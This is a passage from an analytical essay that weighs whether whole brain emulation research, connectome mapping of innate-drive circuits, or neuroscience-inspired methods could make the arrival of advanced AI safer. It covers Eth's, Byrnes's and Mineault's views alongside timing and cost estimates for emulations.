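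The left arm of Eth's curve fits today's AI less well. Eth pictured programmers devising the algorithms that make a system intelligent, whereas today's engineers write a training procedure that sets billions of weights nobody chose individually. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a trained model, but developers still find out much of what it can do by testing it. Bostrom's complaint that neuromorphic AI can work before anyone understands it therefore also applies to the leading systems of 2026. The left end of the curve should be lower than Eth drew it, which would make the dip in the middle shallower.

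Neuromorphic AI could bring its own safety problems. Researchers have spent years developing ways to inspect and test transformers, and some of those methods might not work on a new design. Flourish's founders intend their system to learn continuously, so it could also change after testing. Both kinds of machine are poorly understood, but people have much more experience with transformers.

The right arm depends on an emulation being faithful enough to keep a person's character. Eth argues that brains tolerate small errors and that psychologists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes the processing that happens within seconds from the slower processes by which neurons change. The fast processing seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower processes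 look more fragile. Antidepressants alter emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory, and lack of sleep disrupts learning. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal in a short interview and then change over weeks, as if it were constantly taking a drug.

Even a perfect copy of a human brain would have human failings. *Superintelligence 27* notes that people are often not very nice, and that an emulation may need less accuracy to earn money than to keep its original's values. Eth concedes that although the first people to become emulations might be unusually ethical, employers in a competitive market would copy the most profitable workers instead.

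Eth still prefers emulation to come first, because fast, clever emulations could help people design a safer AI. To favour it over neuromorphic AI, he recommends developing nanoscale probes that record activity inside synapses in a living brain. He thinks emulation probably needs such detail to succeed, while neuromorphic AI might not. This seems risky, because probes that showed how synapses change during learning would also provide evidence to researchers looking for the brain's learning rule, who could use it long before anyone finished an emulation.

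### Copying kindness before intelligence

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to arrive whether or not anyone wants it, and he would rather prepare for it. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he agrees with the essay about projects that aim at full emulation but makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. He wants to find the circuits behind human social instincts, such as compassion, before someone works out the cortex's learning algorithm, so that engineers could give a brain-like AI similar drives.

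His case depends on a difference between the cortex and the circuits for innate drives. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform algorithm, so a small study of one patch can reveal nearly as much about it as a map of the whole brain. Thousands of such studies already exist, so a large map would add little to the danger. The circuits for innate drives consist of a few thousand groups of neurons, and by his estimate biologists characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome wouldn't explain what each group does, but it could show which ones deserve study first.

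Byrnes also argues that researchers won't produce this knowledge by default. A company needs a powerful learning algorithm to build general AI but can give it almost any goal, so few AI researchers study what the goal should be. However, if Marblestone is right that innate signals help children learn quickly, the map of circuits Byrnes wants would also help a company build a more capable system.

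The essay's defender replies that research that avoids the core of intelligence is safe for the same reason it won't work. On this view, nobody can say what a mind values without understanding how its goals hold up as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes answers that people hand the future to their children without solving that problem, and that a good disposition may be the most anyone can aim for. The reply is that children share our values because they are human, and a machine with a few instincts copied from humans might not.

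Jain and Lichtman point out that wiring maps mostly miss the chemicals that reconfigure whole circuits, and the hypothalamus uses many of them. Byrnes's project would therefore probably need maps with molecular labels, and he suggests 2040 or 2050 for even a basic human connectome. In 2025 he estimated that brain-like AI was 5 to 25 years away, so it could arrive as early as 2030, before those maps exist.

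Brain data could also be useful sooner and in less ambitious ways. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Zador, describes several. One is making image classifiers harder to fool. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Classifiers trained to match recordings from the visual cortex of mice or monkeys, as well as to label pictures, became somewhat more resistant to such changes. The roadmap also covers training AI on recordings of human brains, inferring the brain's goals from its activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks.

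These proposals don't require building a new kind of mind, so the coupling argument is weaker against most of them. But their benefits may be small. Engineers can make a classifier more robust by training it directly on altered pictures, which is much cheaper than recording a monkey's brain activity. And matching the visual cortex would at best help a machine see as people do, which has little to do with whether its goals match theirs.

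### Could an emulation come in time?

The arguments for developing emulation first all assume that it could come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that it almost certainly won't. The paper predicts general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while Schons's optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Even that emulation would probably be a generic brain whose synapses can't learn, so it might behave plausibly for minutes at most.

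Emulations would also be expensive and few at first. By the memo's estimate, each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and think at most about five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $4,000 to $16,000 at best. Eth, by contrast, relied on Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think a thousand times faster than people. The Colossus 2 data centre could run about 40 to 150 of the emulations the memo describes. A few dozen experts working at five times normal speed would be a modest addition to the human researchers already studying AI safety.

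The memo therefore expresses doubt that funding emulation before general AI arrives is a good way to reduce risk. Spending $100 million would have about a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, according to a rough calculation. That figure is the product of several guesses and deserves little weight by itself, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Emulation would help mainly if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI, kept the agreement long enough for scientists to work out the biology, and then found something that emulated people could do and ordinary people couldn't.

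The memo acknowledges that much larger budgets could make emulation arrive sooner. Emulation is still a tiny field, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. But if the coupling argument is right, a crash programme on that scale would also fund the partial results most useful for building neuromorphic AI, and a pause in AI development would have to cover those results too.
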